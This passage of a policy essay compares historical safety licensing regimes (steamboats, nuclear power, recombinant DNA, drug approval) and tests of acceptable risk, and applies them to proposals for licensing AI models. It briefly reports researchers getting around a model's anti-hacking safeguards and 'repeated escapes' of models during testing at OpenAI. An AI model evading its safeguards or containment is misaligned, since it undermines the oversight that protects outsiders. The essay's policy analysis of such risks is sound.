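| Staged release | A few users get the product first, and others follow if nothing goes wrong | Harms show early, and the maker can withdraw the product |
| Expiry unless renewed | A rule or permission lapses on a set date | Knowledge is changing quickly |

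An American reactor licence lasts up to 40 years before the owner must apply to renew it. Congress originally passed the Price-Anderson Act for ten years and has renewed it several times. An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule, but it also lets an industry end a rule it dislikes just by blocking its renewal.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats were the first machines for which the US government wrote safety rules. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how an explosion near Memphis in 1830 killed about 60 people and led the Treasury to pay for research into the cause. Scientists at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including one that boiler water broke down into explosive hydrogen. A bill to require inspections failed in 1832. Congress passed one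 in July 1838, less than three months after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people.

The U.S. Congress' 1838 *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required a boiler inspection every six months but did not tell inspectors what to check. A federal judge appointed the inspectors when an owner applied, and the owner paid each one $5. The certificate gave only the inspector's "opinion" that the boiler was sound. The Act also relied on liability, treating an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had little money.

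The explosions continued. The encyclopedia article *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. Senator John Davis of Massachusetts drafted the new bill with help from Alfred Guthrie, an Illinois engineer who had inspected about 200 steamboats at his own expense.

This time the U.S. Congress barred customs officers from licensing a passenger steamboat without "satisfactory evidence" that it complied with the law. Every year inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water and pumping it to a pressure above its working limit. A standard new high-pressure boiler could work at up to 110 pounds per square inch, so it had to withstand 165 in the test. Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give written reasons. Inspectors could also license engineers and pilots, and were now paid by the government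 rather than the owners. According to Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents*, the president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the system. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the presumption of negligence.

Langlois and colleagues measured explosions on the western rivers per mile travelled by passengers and crew. They found no effect from the 1838 Act, but between 1853 and 1860 the yearly rates totalled about 63% less than the earlier trend predicted. The gap narrowed from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860 because the predicted rate was also falling. Boats had been getting safer since the 1820s, and shortly before 1852 many owners had installed pumps that kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat was docked. The 1852 Act probably sped up an improvement that was already under way.

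The steamboat law's earliest results made it look more effective than it was. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter claimed that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months. Data collected by Langlois and colleagues imply that boiler explosions killed about 238 people on the western rivers in 1852 and 10 in 1853, but 114 in 1854.

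A yearly inspection also can't cover what an owner does between inspections. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, a few days after a mechanic had patched a leaking boiler. The ship was carrying more than five times its legal number of passengers. *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history* (Budimir, 2025) gives estimates of 1,500 to over 1,800 deaths.

### Civilian nuclear power

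Nuclear power began under a complete ban on private reactors. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress passed mainly to keep control of weapons material, gave a government monopoly to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors under licence. It did so because it and President Eisenhower wanted a civilian industry, not because of an accident.

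The 1954 Act called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety without defining the term, so the Commission wrote the detailed rules. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. To get the permit, it had to describe the design and the site and analyse the worst accident engineers considered credible. It could leave some safety questions unresolved until it applied for the licence.

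This arrangement caused trouble at the Fermi plant, a new type of reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. In 1956 the Commission's expert advisers said there was not enough information to be confident that the reactor could run safely there. The Commission issued the construction permit anyway, on the understanding that the company would answer the open questions before it started the reactor. Trade unions sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961 by seven votes to two. Justice Douglas, who had written the *Causby* opinion, dissented, warning that once a company had spent millions on a plant, officials would find it hard to refuse the licence. In 1966 a loose piece of metal in the reactor blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

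Critics also objected that the Commission was promoting the industry it was supposed to police. Congress split it up in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing the next year. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the new agency required better training for operators and changes to control rooms. It later adopted numerical safety goals. Since 1989 it has offered a single licence for building and running a plant, which lets a company settle most design questions before spending billions of dollars. Nobody can say how many accidents licensing prevented, because there was no similar American industry without it. Economists disagree about how much of the rise in construction costs was due to licensing.

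### Recombinant DNA

Scientists themselves proposed the first controls on recombinant DNA, before anyone had been hurt. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and on experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

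The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Harold Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls that the organisers invited only five non-scientists, all of them lawyers. Nobody could quantify the risk, but the participants could rank experiments by how bad an escape might be, and they proposed stricter containment for the worse ones.

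The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the proposal into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building with airlocks, and three levels of biological containment. The higher biological levels required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also banned a few experiments. Universities that broke the rules risked losing their grants, while private companies followed them voluntarily.

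NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. Its own scientists tried to produce the feared result by cloning the DNA of a mouse tumour virus in bacteria and exposing mice to them. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. By the early 1980s NIH had exempted most experiments or moved them to the lowest levels of containment. The guidelines were easy to revise because they were conditions on grants, which NIH could change without asking Congress.

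### Drug approval after thalidomide

Since 1938, American companies have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that new drugs are safe. The requirement came a year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. But an application took effect automatically if the agency did not object in time. In September 1960 the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept asking for better evidence. She had not approved the drug by November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked it to severe birth defects. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with these defects.

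The FDA counted 17 such children in the United States. Some of their mothers had taken pills from Richardson-Merrell, which had sent more than two million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use. The company did not need the FDA's permission to send them.

The scandal rescued a bill by Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating drug prices since 1959. The 1962 amendments required a company to submit its plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and wait for the agency's approval before selling it. The requirement to prove effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative, but control over the trials might have protected some of the American children.

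An agency that approves drugs can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a good one. Suppose a drug has a 10% chance of killing 30,000 people and a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives a year, and a two-year review would show which. The review prevents 3,000 expected deaths and causes 1,800 through delay, so it is worthwhile. If the chance of disaster is only 5%, the review prevents 1,500 expected deaths and causes 1,900. In either case, officials have a reason to err towards delay, because the victims of a harmful drug can complain to Congress, while patients who would have survived with an earlier approval seldom know it.

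The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 a year afterwards, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that drug research had slowed in Britain as well. In 1992, under pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA made an exception for some drugs for serious diseases, approving them on early signs of benefit, such as improved blood test results, provided the company did further studies afterwards.

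### Burdens on the wrong machines

In 1865 the British Parliament, worried that heavy steam engines frightened horses and damaged roads, passed a Locomotive Act that limited them to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Each engine needed at least three people to operate it, one of whom had to walk 60 yards in front with a red flag. These rules were tolerable for a slow engine hauling wagons, but they applied to any road vehicle that did not rely on animals, including the much lighter motor cars that arrived later. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but somebody still had to walk in front until Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons in 1896. By then French and German manufacturers were well ahead, partly because of the Act.

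Requiring permission in advance can also protect an old technology from a safer new one. *Who Will Protect Us from Our Protectors?*, a Manhattan Institute essay from the 1980s, argues that American law presumed old products safe and new ones dangerous until proven otherwise. Companies had to submit each new chemical to the government for review, while tens of thousands of existing ones stayed on sale unless officials took action. The essay estimates that coal power killed about 500 Americans a year when nuclear plants had killed almost none, yet regulators made it easier to keep burning coal.

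The essay is advocacy, and it lists useful drugs that reached Americans late without counting the harmful ones that never reached them. Its comparison of coal and nuclear power is stronger, and later studies have put the toll from coal smoke far higher than it did. A regulator who refuses permission should therefore ask what people will use instead. Regulators can also put the old technology through the same test as the new one. After 1962 the FDA reviewed some 3,400 older drugs and found about 1,050 ineffective. In 2016 Congress ordered a review of existing chemicals.

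### Licensing AI models

No US statute requires a licence for AI models. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September relies largely on voluntary measures. An opinion article in Observer recommends treating AI models more like drugs, with companies free to experiment in their laboratories but required to evaluate a model thoroughly before releasing it broadly.

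The best argument for requiring permission first is that the company, which knows most about the model, would have to produce the evidence before millions of people used it. Drugs are easier to test, however. A trial gives a fixed compound to patients with a particular illness, whereas people use AI models for tasks nobody planned, and new tools can make a model more capable after its approval. The consequences of a wrong approval may also be worse because, unlike a drug, a model can't be recalled once its weights are public.

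Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes a licensing agency modelled on the FDA. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that a general-purpose technology creates too wide a range of risks for one licensing body to handle. He also expects political pressure from the industry and its opponents, and thinks licensing would concentrate too much power over a technology that the whole economy will use. He prefers national transparency rules, government tests for national-security risks, and private organisations that verify developers' claims.

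Ball is right that no agency could approve a model for every use from tax advice to surgery. But a licence could be limited to a few severe risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, which are among those he wants transparency rules to address. Existing agencies could continue to regulate medical and financial uses. The private verifiers he proposes would also need some protection from the conflict of interest that arose in 1838, when steamboat owners paid their own inspectors.

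His worry about concentrated power is harder to answer, and events in June 2026 supported it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department reversed the order on 30 June after a review. By then, Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days.

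Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary licensing regime because the government had published no test or threshold, and notes that the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. But officials did this without a licensing law, so refusing to create a licensing agency had not prevented them from using such power. A statute could at least have required them to apply a known test and explain a refusal, as the 1852 Act did.

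Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, writes that in October the administration had still not published its framework for licensing models, and that nobody outside could tell which models it covered. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, this would in effect write the administration's licensing practice into law.

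Anthropic has proposed a narrower power. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that under the company's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. It would need to show an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of at least 50 people being killed or seriously injured. This would protect developers from another sudden shutdown. However, the government would have to prove that a disaster is close, whereas under a licence the developer has to show that a model is safe enough. The government would often lose when nobody has measured the risk, as would a party who had to prove such a risk in a negligence case.

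A more restrictive proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require approval for each deployment. It would also permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability, according to the Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The pause would cover a whole industry's most advanced work and last until the department had been created and had finished its rules, whereas the DNA moratorium covered two kinds of experiment and ended after about seven months.

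Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring AI companies to get a federal charter and have it reapproved every ten years (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). Ten years is a long time in this industry, since a charter granted in 2016 would have predated ChatGPT by six years.

### Models that never reach the market

Rules that apply when a product goes on sale can miss accidents involving unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face breach. Stijn Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, notes that internal research models and testing before release generally fall outside the EU's AI Act.

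American legislators have left a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. The bill also covers a system only if it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which a newly released model could not have done.

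The comparison with drugs supports some control over laboratories. A chemist can make a new compound without asking the FDA, but a company can't give it to people without first submitting its plans, because a new drug can cause serious harm, as thalidomide did. Testing a model's hacking skills where it might reach the internet is more like a trial on people than like laboratory work, since it could hurt outsiders who never agreed to take part.

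The NIH guidelines are a closer precedent because, as Green notes, they mainly restricted experiments rather than products. Green also thought that good laboratory practice generally made outside regulation of research unnecessary, but that is difficult to argue for AI testing after the repeated escapes at OpenAI. Similar guidelines for AI could let a weak model run on an ordinary office network but require an isolated network and outside monitoring for a model that might be able to hack. Nobody knows what a new model can do before testing it, so the first tests would need strict containment, which the developer could relax if the results were reassuring. A government would need a statute to impose such rules on AI companies because they do not depend on its grants.

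Two current proposals would regulate AI before it is deployed. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators in AI companies to test models before any deployment, internal or external. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the main bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The Sanders and Casar bill would apply earlier, requiring permission to develop advanced AI at all. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the head of the new department would define "advanced" and could change the definition as the technology developed. That would avoid the Locomotive Act's mistake of fixing one rule for machines nobody had yet built, but it would also give a single official the kind of power Ball warns about.

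## Choosing a test of acceptable risk

An official who can refuse permission for a new machine needs a test of how much danger is too much. There are seven main tests. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that the choice between them may reflect an ethical view, though people who use the tests rarely say so.

| Test | Rule | Ethical idea | Legal example |
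|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Nobody may face more than a set level of risk | Everyone has a right to some protection, whatever others would gain | US ban on colour additives that cause cancer |
| ALARP | Reduce the risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth | People who endanger others owe them more than a break-even calculation | UK Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 |
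| Cost-benefit analysis | Take a precaution if its benefits exceed its costs | The best decision does the most good overall | President Reagan's 1981 order on new regulations |
| Best available technology | Use the most effective methods the industry can afford | People who create a danger should do their best to control it | US limits on cotton dust |
| No worse than what exists | A new product must be at least as safe as the old one | Progress should not leave people less safe | UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
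| Consent | A risk is acceptable if the people exposed to it agree, knowing the facts | People may decide for themselves | US law on private spaceflight |
| Precaution | Act against a serious threat before scientists have proved it | Under uncertainty, a missed danger is worse than a false alarm | EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed |

### Fixed limits

A limit on individual risk protects people whom a majority might otherwise sacrifice. A factory that would put its neighbours above the limit is not allowed to open, however cheap its products would be. However, a fixed limit does not account for what people must give up to meet it.

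US food law bans any colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals, which sets the acceptable risk of cancer at zero. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the FDA could not approve a dye called Orange No. 17 for cosmetics, even though the agency had estimated the lifetime risk of cancer from it at no more than 1 in 19 billion.

Supporters of fixed limits can reply that the problem is setting the limit at zero. A limit above zero still prevents an applicant from arguing, case by case, that its own product deserves an exception. According to Econlib's *Risk and Safety*, the popular figure of one in a million comes from the FDA's search for a number that was practically zero. It is strict, since an average person has about that chance of dying in any given hour.

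### *Edwards* and "reasonably practicable"

ALARP comes from a court case about a British mining accident. A miner called Edwards died when part of an underground road collapsed, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran the country's nationalised mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure, unless they could prove that this was not "reasonably practicable". The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal answered that the Board only had to shore up the roads that needed it. The Board lost because it had not weighed the cost of supporting those roads against the danger.

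In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant by comparison. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, still calls *Edwards* the key case. Parliament used the phrase that *Edwards* interpreted, "reasonably practicable", in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers nearly all employers.

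*Edwards* is stricter than the Hand test in two ways. The 1911 Act put the burden of proof on the mine owner rather than the injured person, and Asquith's reading required the owner to spend more than the break-even amount. The burden of proof matters most for a technology without a record, because the company has to show that the danger is small enough to leave alone.

Suppose a chemical plant will run for another 25 years. A £5 million safety system would cut the yearly chance of an explosion from 1 in 400 to 1 in 2,000, a reduction of 1 in 500. The explosion would kill ten people, and the regulator values each death avoided at £2 million, so the harm comes to £20 million. Over 25 years the system averts 25 × 1/500 × £20 million, or £1 million of expected harm. Its cost is therefore five times its benefit, and the answer depends on where "gross" begins:

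| Disproportion becomes gross at | The most the company must spend | Must it buy the £5 million system? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times the benefit (ordinary cost-benefit analysis) | £1 million | No |
| 3 times | £3 million | No |
| 10 times | £10 million | Yes |

British courts have never fixed the factor, and HSE has no formula for it. UKOPA (2025), an association of pipeline operators, lists rules of thumb that nuclear inspectors took from a 1987 public inquiry. These set the factor at up to 3 for workers, at 2 for low risks to the public, and at 10 for high risks to the public. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, the company should also subtract any savings the measure brings from its purchase price. If the new system saved £2.5 million in repairs, its net cost would be £2.5 million, and the company would have to buy it even at a factor of 3.

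This vagueness has produced a campaign to change the law. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 UK Supreme Court judgment that called the gross disproportion test an "unjustified gloss" on the statute. In November 2025 a government taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended asking what is "proportionate" instead. Nail's law firm had proposed almost the same wording to the taskforce. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026 (39 Essex Chambers, *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, 2026). But *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only ten of them by September, and that some promised clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

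A smaller margin may be reasonable for reactors, which have decades of operating data. It is harder to defend for a new technology, because the estimate of harm could easily be ten times too low. If the safety system in the example actually averted £10 million of harm, it would be worth buying under any version of the test.

ALARP also sets no upper limit on risk. A company could do everything reasonably practicable and still put people in great danger, because every further precaution was ruinously expensive. Regulators therefore add a limit. Under the UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator in assessing ALARP*, a company that wants to launch rockets must show that its risks are ALARP, and the regulator must separately decide whether the remaining risk to people on the ground is acceptable.

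### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on every gain and loss, including deaths, and a precaution passes if the gains exceed the losses. President Reagan's 1981 order told US agencies not to issue a regulation unless its potential benefits to society outweighed its potential costs, as far as the law allowed. *Risk within Reason* argues that society overreacts to rare but striking dangers, such as traces of cancer-causing chemicals, and spends too little on familiar ones, such as driving. An agency that compared costs and benefits could move money to where it would save the most lives.

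The legal scholar Gregory Keating (2018) criticises this approach in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* by appealing to what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Someone can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later because the same person suffers and benefits, but when somebody else benefits, nothing makes up the sufferer's loss. Suppose a factory could save four workers' lives with a £10 million guard on its machines, and its 10 million customers would each pay £1 more. If each life is valued at £2 million, the guard brings only £8 million of benefit, so it fails the cost-benefit test and four workers die so that each customer can save £1.

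Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that every safety rule puts a price on life, and that their method does so openly. If £10 million spent on road crossings would save eight people, spending it on the guard instead means four more people die. This reply is good when a government really would spend the money on crossings, but weaker when the money would otherwise stay with the factory's customers.

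Like the Hand test, the method also gives no firm answer when nobody knows the probability of a disaster.

### The *Benzene* decision

In the United States, the main dispute about acceptable risk concerned benzene, an industrial solvent that causes leukaemia. Congress had told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit toxic substances so that, as far as feasible, no worker would suffer material harm to their health. OSHA reasoned that if a chemical causes cancer and nobody knows a safe dose, the limit should be as low as industry can manage. In 1978 it cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, as *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (2011) describes. Most of the evidence came from workers who had breathed air with much more than 10 parts per million.

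The oil industry sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the new limit. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The five justices gave different reasons, and Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the largest group. Washington Legal Foundation (2020) summarises his opinion as requiring OSHA to find a "significant risk" to health before it sets a standard for a toxic substance.

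Stevens gave two examples instead of fixing a number. If a glass of chlorinated water carried a 1 in 1 billion chance of fatal cancer, nobody could call the risk significant. A reasonable person might well call it significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left agencies to decide where between them to draw the line.

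According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Lewis Powell would also have required the rule's costs to be reasonably related to its benefits. In his U.S. Supreme Court dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall accused Stevens of ignoring the statute's plain meaning. He also objected that the ruling made workers bear the consequences of medical uncertainty, since they would keep breathing benzene while scientists worked out the risk.

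OSHA did the calculations and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, so the old limit stayed in force for seven years after the ruling. The requirement to show a significant risk does stop an agency from making others spend money on trivial dangers, and regulators can often produce the evidence for an established chemical. But they have only theory and laboratory tests to show a significant risk from a technology nobody has used yet. A country that applied the *Benzene* rule to new technologies would let most of them go ahead, while one that applied the rule in *Edwards* would expect their makers to justify the risk.

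### Best available technology and comparison with what exists

The year after *Benzene*, textile companies asked the U.S. Supreme Court to require cost-benefit analysis for OSHA's limit on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease. The justices refused, holding that Congress had already weighed the costs and benefits when it told the agency to protect workers as far as feasible. Once OSHA has found a significant risk, it may require the strictest controls that the industry has the technology and money to install.

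A rule that requires the best available controls can be applied without estimating how likely an accident is, and an inspector can check whether a mill has fitted the right ventilation. The rule also becomes stricter as technology improves. However, the best available controls may still leave a great deal of danger. If nobody knows how to make an advanced AI model reliable, a developer could use the best methods in the industry and still release a dangerous model. Supporters can answer that the rule is a minimum, which a regulator can combine with a limit on the remaining risk.

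A regulator can instead compare the new technology with what people already use. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Comparing the two avoids the bias towards old technology that let coal plants keep running while regulators discouraged nuclear ones. For AI, this approach leads to the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond that of existing tools.

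Comparison can let through a dangerous product if the older one was dangerous too. Since 1976, American manufacturers have been able to sell many medical devices by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA cleared an all-metal hip implant this way in 2005, and its manufacturer recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation within five years. A long series of such comparisons can also add up to a large change that no regulator has examined. The British wording deals with part of this problem by comparing self-driving cars with careful drivers rather than average ones. But the test can't be applied to technologies that have no predecessor.

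### Consent and Starr's 1969 study

Consent works best for people who choose a danger for themselves. Under a 2004 US law, a company may fly paying passengers into space if it tells them in writing that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they agree in writing. People living under the flight path have not agreed to the risk. Asking all of them would be impractical, and a single refusal could ground every flight.

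One reply is that a legislature can agree on the public's behalf. Another is to find out how much risk people generally accept, as the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to do in 1969. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, he assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between danger and benefit by trial and error. If so, accident statistics would show what people tolerate. He compared deaths per hour of exposure with the estimated dollar benefit to each person for activities such as driving, flying and hunting.

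Starr concluded that people seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. They also seemed to judge other dangers against the ordinary risk of dying from disease. Starr also concluded that acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's calculations with his own data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, so twice the benefit went with only about 3.5 times the risk. The involuntary curve had just four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, and without that point the power was about six, so twice the benefit went with 64 times the risk. The inputs were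 also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by another reasonable method. They thought personal control probably does affect what people accept, but considered any exact ratio speculative.

### Fischhoff's survey

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published *How safe is safe enough?*, which reports a survey of 76 people recruited in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. The participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some rated the benefits to society and others the risk of death. All of them then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

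They also scored every activity on nine seven-point scales, such as how new and voluntary the risk was, how well scientists understood it, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. The scores clustered into two groups, which the researchers called "dread" and "unknown risk". Dread covered risks that were catastrophic, probably fatal and instinctively frightening, and unknown risk covered those that were new, delayed, involuntary or poorly understood.

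In about half of the judgments, people said the activity should be safer, and in only 10% they said it could be riskier. People accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of 0.42 in one group and 0.31 in the other (1 would be a perfect correlation).

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes a 2013 repeat of the survey with 75 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the risks had barely changed in 35 years, and dread and uncertainty still explained it. But the link between benefit and acceptable risk had disappeared. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, but on average found that risk about acceptable. Cars scored 50, yet the participants who had rated risks wanted cars nearly eight times safer. Both samples were small, and neither was a cross-section of the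 public.

Starr's method and Fischhoff's disagree because Starr's relies on accident statistics and Fischhoff's on surveys. Accident statistics reflect the risks people tolerate given their income, the law and what they know. A commuter who drives an old car may want a safer one but be unable to afford it. Starr's method counts that risk as accepted, while a survey lets the commuter object to it. But survey participants can demand a car eight times safer without paying for it, so their answers may exaggerate how much safety they would buy.

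The disagreement is also about Starr's starting assumption that society has found an acceptable balance by trial and error. If people think half of existing risks are too high, society has not yet found that balance. In the survey, involuntary risks also tended to be unfamiliar, so unease about new things could explain some of the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks that Starr attributed to choice.

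Neither observed behaviour nor surveys can set a limit for a technology without precedent, because there is no behaviour to observe and people answering a survey would be guessing about its dangers. Surveys are still useful to a regulator because they show that part of what people dread is an accident that kills many at once. A count of expected deaths doesn't capture that concern, which is the reason for measuring societal risk separately.

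### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is that governments should not wait for proof of harm before acting to prevent it. Under its best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

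EU law requires environmental policy to follow the precautionary principle, and courts have applied it to health. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that resistant bacteria would spread from animals to people, though scientists had not proved that this happened. An EU court upheld the ban in 2002. It also held that regulators need some scientific evidence and can't act on a purely hypothetical danger.

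The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning nuclear power may prevent a meltdown, but it may also lead to more deaths from coal smoke. If a government must avoid any action that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve nuclear power nor ban it. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others, as when someone who vividly remembers a nuclear accident does not think about coal smoke.

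His objection is convincing against the strong version but weaker against the Rio version, which lets governments weigh costs and only forbids them from using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for inaction. But the Rio version gives governments little guidance on how much to do. Sunstein and others have therefore proposed narrower principles for the worst cases.

When a technology could cause irreversible harm, it can be worth paying to study it before release, up to the expected damage that the study would prevent. Suppose a company could release a product now or first spend £10 million on a year of study that would show whether it is harmful. If there is a 10% chance that the product would cause £200 million of permanent damage, releasing it now has an expected cost of £20 million, so the study is worth paying for. If the company could instead withdraw the product after only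 £50 million of damage, the expected cost would be £5 million, and the company should release it without the study.

The other principle is for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. It tells the decision-maker to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Used everywhere, maximin would be absurd, since the worst outcome of crossing a road is death. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using it only under conditions that he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice:

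- There are no reliable probabilities.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in a disaster nobody would accept.
- The disaster is a realistic possibility, not just an imaginable one.

Suppose releasing a new AI model today would bring £10 billion of benefits if the model is safe and might kill millions of people if it is not. Testing it for another six months would reveal whether it is dangerous but reduce the benefits to £9 billion. If experts consider the disaster realistic but can't agree on its probability, all four conditions hold and the developer should wait, because the extra £1 billion is small compared with the possible deaths of millions of people.

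A permanent ban on advanced AI is harder to justify in this way. It would give up all the benefits, which might include treatments for diseases that kill millions, so many people would deny that losing them matters little. If a country also feared that a hostile rival would build the technology first, banning it and allowing it could both end in catastrophe, and Sunstein's objection would apply again. Gardiner's conditions therefore support a limited delay to answer a specific question much better than a permanent ban.

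## Deriving a numerical risk threshold

A fixed limit needs a number, and so does any upper limit that a regulator adds to ALARP. The best-known numbers come from aviation and nuclear power. They were derived with simple arithmetic and some rough guesses, and people now cite them as models for setting AI limits.

### Aviation's one in a billion

British officials worked out the main aviation threshold in the 1960s, while certifying Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later adopted it, and an appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains the steps:

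1. The officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They guessed that failures of the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these accidents. That left systems with an allowance of one accident per 10 million hours.
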